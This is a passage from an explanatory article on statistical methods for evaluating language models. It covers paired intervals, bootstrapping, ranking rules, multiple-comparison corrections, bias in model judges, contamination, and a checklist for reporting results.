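| Prompts | If the models fail on similar prompts | If their failures are mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 78 | 70 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 18 |
| Only A passes | 2 | 10 |
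| Both fail | 10 | 2 |
| 95% interval for B's lead | 0.8 to 14.9 points | −2.6 to 18.3 points |

These intervals use a method that the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. Let b be the number of prompts that only B passes, and c the number that only A passes. The method adds 1 to each of these counts and 2 to the number of prompts, N. The center of the interval is D = (b − c)/(N + 2), and the interval is

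D ± 1.96 × √([(b + c + 2)/(N + 2) − D²]/(N + 2))

In the Canadian example, the evidence for B is strongest if B passed every question A passed and four more. Even then, the interval for B's lead is −0.7 to 8.6 points, so 100 questions are too few to tell these two models apart.

With several runs per prompt, the evaluator can use a paired cluster bootstrap. It redraws prompts and keeps all runs of both models for each chosen prompt. Because the score is an average, the code only needs to redraw the prompts' differences:

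```python
# a and b hold the two models' results, with one row per prompt.
# The rows must be in the same order, but the number of runs can differ.
d = b.mean(axis=1) - a.mean(axis=1)
N = len(d)
rows = rng.integers(N, size=(10_000, N))
low, high = np.quantile(d[rows].mean(axis=1), [0.025, 0.975])
```

If each model has R runs per prompt, the variance of the average difference is

[B_A + B_B − 2C + (W_A + W_B)/R]/N

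Here C is the covariance of the two models' pass rates across prompts, and B and W are the between-prompt and within-prompt variances of each model. Pairing reduces only the part of the variance that comes from prompts. In the earlier example with 99 programming problems, B was 0.119 and W was 0.041. If both models have these variances, each runs five times per problem, and their pass rates have a correlation of 0.8, the paired interval extends about 5 points on each side, compared with 10 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

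Repeated runs also help more in a paired comparison. In this example, running each prompt five times instead of once narrows the interval for the difference by 30%, but narrows the interval for one model's score by only 11%.

If the comparison concerns only these exact prompts, the variance is (W_A + W_B)/(NR). Pairing then makes no difference, because the remaining noise comes from separate runs of the two models.

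### Small paired samples

The paired bootstrap is unreliable when there are few prompts and each is run only once. In Arawjo's simulations, none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended coverage on paired pass/fail data, even with 100 prompts. This is partly because only the prompts on which the models disagree affect the difference in their pass rates. If two models agree on all 50 prompts, the bootstrap interval has zero width, while the Bonett-Price interval extends 5.3 percentage points on each side of zero.

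Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of results. It did much better in their tests than the normal approximation and the bootstrap. Arawjo compared it with the Bonett-Price interval, which had better coverage in the worst cases, falsely indicated a difference less often and was much faster to compute. The Bonett-Price interval is therefore a good default for fewer than about 100 prompts run once each.

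Two models may still differ when the interval for their difference includes zero. In the example where failures were mostly unrelated, B could be 18 points better. To show that an update has not made a model worse, a developer should choose the largest acceptable drop, perhaps 2 points, and then check that the lower end of the interval for the change is above −2.

### A rule for ranking models

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Hariri and colleagues propose that leaderboards name no winner when credible intervals overlap. They use a uniform prior for each question, so a question with x passes in R runs has a posterior mean of (x + 1)/(R + 2). A model's score is the average of these means, and it ranks models in the same order as the average pass rate.

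They ran models up to 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs it took for a ranking of 11 models to match the 80-run ranking and keep matching it. For HMMT 2025, this took an average of 44.2 runs with their score and 69.5 with the best version of pass@k. For BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. The AIME 2025 ranking did not reliably settle within 80 runs.

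These results support using the average pass rate to rank models by average pass rate, but they are weaker evidence against pass@k than they seem. The 80-run reference ranking was based on average pass rates. Pass@k measures something else, so its true ranking may be different, and more runs would not remove that difference.

The overlap rule is also stricter than the test that Hariri and colleagues use in their rankings. They divide the gap between two scores by √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where σ is a score's posterior standard deviation, and treat the models as different if the result is above 1.645. When the two standard deviations are equal, the 95% intervals are separate only if the result is above 2.77. In one simulation, two models had true average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. Reaching 1.645 took 199 runs per question, and reaching 1.96 took 285. The required number of runs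 grows with the square of the threshold, so the overlap rule would need about 570 runs per question.

Their test correctly does not pair the models' results by question, because the posterior standard deviation covers only run-to-run randomness on a fixed set of questions, which is independent between models. A claim about new questions would need a paired interval. If the gap between the two models varied across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 questions would give a standard error of 1.8 points, however many runs the evaluator made. That is larger than the 1.3-point gap in the simulation.

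The credible intervals need care when there are few runs per question, because the uniform prior pulls every question's estimate toward 0.5. If a model passes all five runs of all 30 questions, its posterior mean is 6/7, or 0.857, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.81 to 0.90, which excludes the observed score of 1. This pull toward 0.5 makes the interval unsuitable for an acceptance decision, though it does not affect the ranking when every model has the same number of runs.

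### Comparing many models or prompt versions

The more models or prompt versions an evaluator compares, the more likely they are to find a difference that is only due to chance. Eight prompt versions make 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, there is about a 50% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ.

The best score in a group also tends to be too high, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky. If eight equally good versions have independent standard errors of 3 points, the highest score will exceed the true rate by 4.3 points on average. Retesting the winner on a fresh set of prompts removes this bias.

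Arawjo shows how hard it is to choose the best of eight prompts with little data. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, sorted 120 support tickets into categories with each prompt. Arawjo then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets and treated the results on all 120 as the truth. The prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was suboptimal 43% of the time.

The usual way to correct for multiple comparisons is to widen every interval so that all of them contain their true differences at once 95% of the time. The Šidák correction does this by giving each of m comparisons an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/m). For 28 comparisons, this rate is 0.18%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.12. Even with this correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett-Price intervals.

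Because of this caution, small tests are rarely conclusive. The corrected Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. The 97% figure is probably optimistic, because each 80-ticket draw contained two-thirds of the tickets used to define the true result.

For p-values, Arawjo recommends methods that are less strict than a plain correction. Shaffer's procedure uses logical links between comparisons. For instance, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so fewer false findings are possible among the remaining pairs. The Romano-Wolf procedure uses resampling to account for correlations between comparisons, and Arawjo suggests it for 30 or more prompts. An evaluator can also reduce the problem by planning fewer comparisons. Testing seven new versions against the current one takes seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed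 to compare every pair.

Another option is to analyze all the language models together. NIST did this with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, using generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate each question's difficulty alongside each language model's performance. NIST found that this often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The extra precision depends on the regression's assumptions, and someone who compares many pairs of language models still has to account for the number of comparisons.

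### Errors that the interval does not cover

All these intervals describe chance variation in the recorded passes and failures, so they don't account for errors in the records. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good outputs and accepts 10% of bad ones. A model with a true pass rate of 96% will have a measured rate of 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 91.6%. With enough runs, the evaluator would become almost certain that the model fails a 95% requirement, even though its true pass rate meets it.

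A language model used as a judge can create false differences if it favors one system's style. Arawjo had six models grade 860 essays by English learners on four topics. On a sample of the essays, the models' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with those of trained human raters, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". A standard test on the models' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

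Prediction-powered inference corrects for this kind of bias by using a random sample of human labels. Suppose a judge passes 850 of 1,000 outputs, and then people and the judge both grade another 100. The judge passes eight that the people fail and fails two that they pass, so its pass rate is 6 points too high on this sample. The corrected estimate is 85% − 6 = 79%. Its interval includes the uncertainty of the correction and runs from about 72% to 86%, whereas the Wilson interval for the judge's scores alone is 83% to 87%. On the essay data, a test with this type of correction no longer found a difference (p = 0.31).

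Arawjo advises correcting a judge's scores even if the judge seems to agree well with people. He also advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each system. Developers who tune the judge need separate labels for that, because tuning it on these labels would make it look more accurate than it is.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The interval may be right for those questions while the model does much worse on unfamiliar ones. ISED proposes keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private sets. The two sets need to be similar in difficulty, since a gap in scores could otherwise come from one set having harder questions.

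Unrepresentative prompts cause a similar error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not show that a model can handle large numbers. An interval for new prompts treats the questions as a random sample, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed in the paper used any random sampling to choose questions.

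The interval also covers only the prompt wording and model version that the evaluator tested. When a provider updates the model, the old interval no longer applies, but the evaluator can rerun the same prompts and calculate a paired difference to check whether performance has changed.

### What to report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, that introduced or substantially changed language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately across the survey's questions. Practice may also have improved since 2024. Without these statistics, readers often cannot tell which reported differences are reliable, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly adds that their absence does not make every difference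 noise.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidelines in January 2026, and one of their three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, but its guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

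ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from repeating the evaluation with similar questions, but that range is a prediction interval, which is wider than a confidence interval. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the methods, the model's settings, any human checks of automated scores and any conflicts of interest. The checklist below includes these items and adds the details readers need to interpret repeated runs.

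- **Purpose:** the decision or claim that the result should inform, and any required pass rate.
- **System:** the model version, settings, tools and dates of the runs.
- **Prompts:** their number, source and wording, and how the evaluator chose them.
- **Runs:** the number per prompt, how the evaluator set it, and any early looks at the results.
- **Scoring:** the definition of a pass, the treatment of timeouts, refusals and missing runs, and the results of human checks.
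- **Target:** one prompt, a fixed benchmark or new prompts.
- **Result:** the counts, the score and the interval, with its confidence level and method.
- **Comparisons:** the interval for each difference, whether it is paired, and how many models and prompt versions the evaluator tried, including any left out of the report.
- **Limits:** possible contamination, untested wordings and other known gaps.
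- **Interests:** any relationship with the model's developer.

Publishing the passes and failures for each prompt also lets others make paired comparisons. If the prompts have to stay private, evaluators can identify them by number.

A full statement can still be short. This invented example uses the figures from the earlier case with 99 programming problems:

> We tested whether Model M, version of October 1, 2026, can solve at least 75% of new programming problems like those our customers send. We drew 99 problems at random from last quarter's requests and ran each five times between November 2 and 8, at a temperature of 0.3 and without tools. We set these numbers in advance and did not look at the results early. A run passed if its program passed every test within the time limit. We counted timeouts and refusals as failures, and no runs were missing. The model passed 396 of 495 runs (80.0%).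 The 95% interval for new problems of this kind is 72.1% to 86.1%, from the Wilson formula with an effective sample size of 124.5. For these 99 problems alone, it is 78.2% to 81.8%, from run-to-run variation. The result does not establish that the model meets the 75% requirement. Two programmers checked 60 randomly chosen outputs and agreed with the automatic tests on 59. We tested one model and one wording of the instructions. The requests were never public, but we cannot rule out that similar problems were in the training data. We have no financial ties to the developer.
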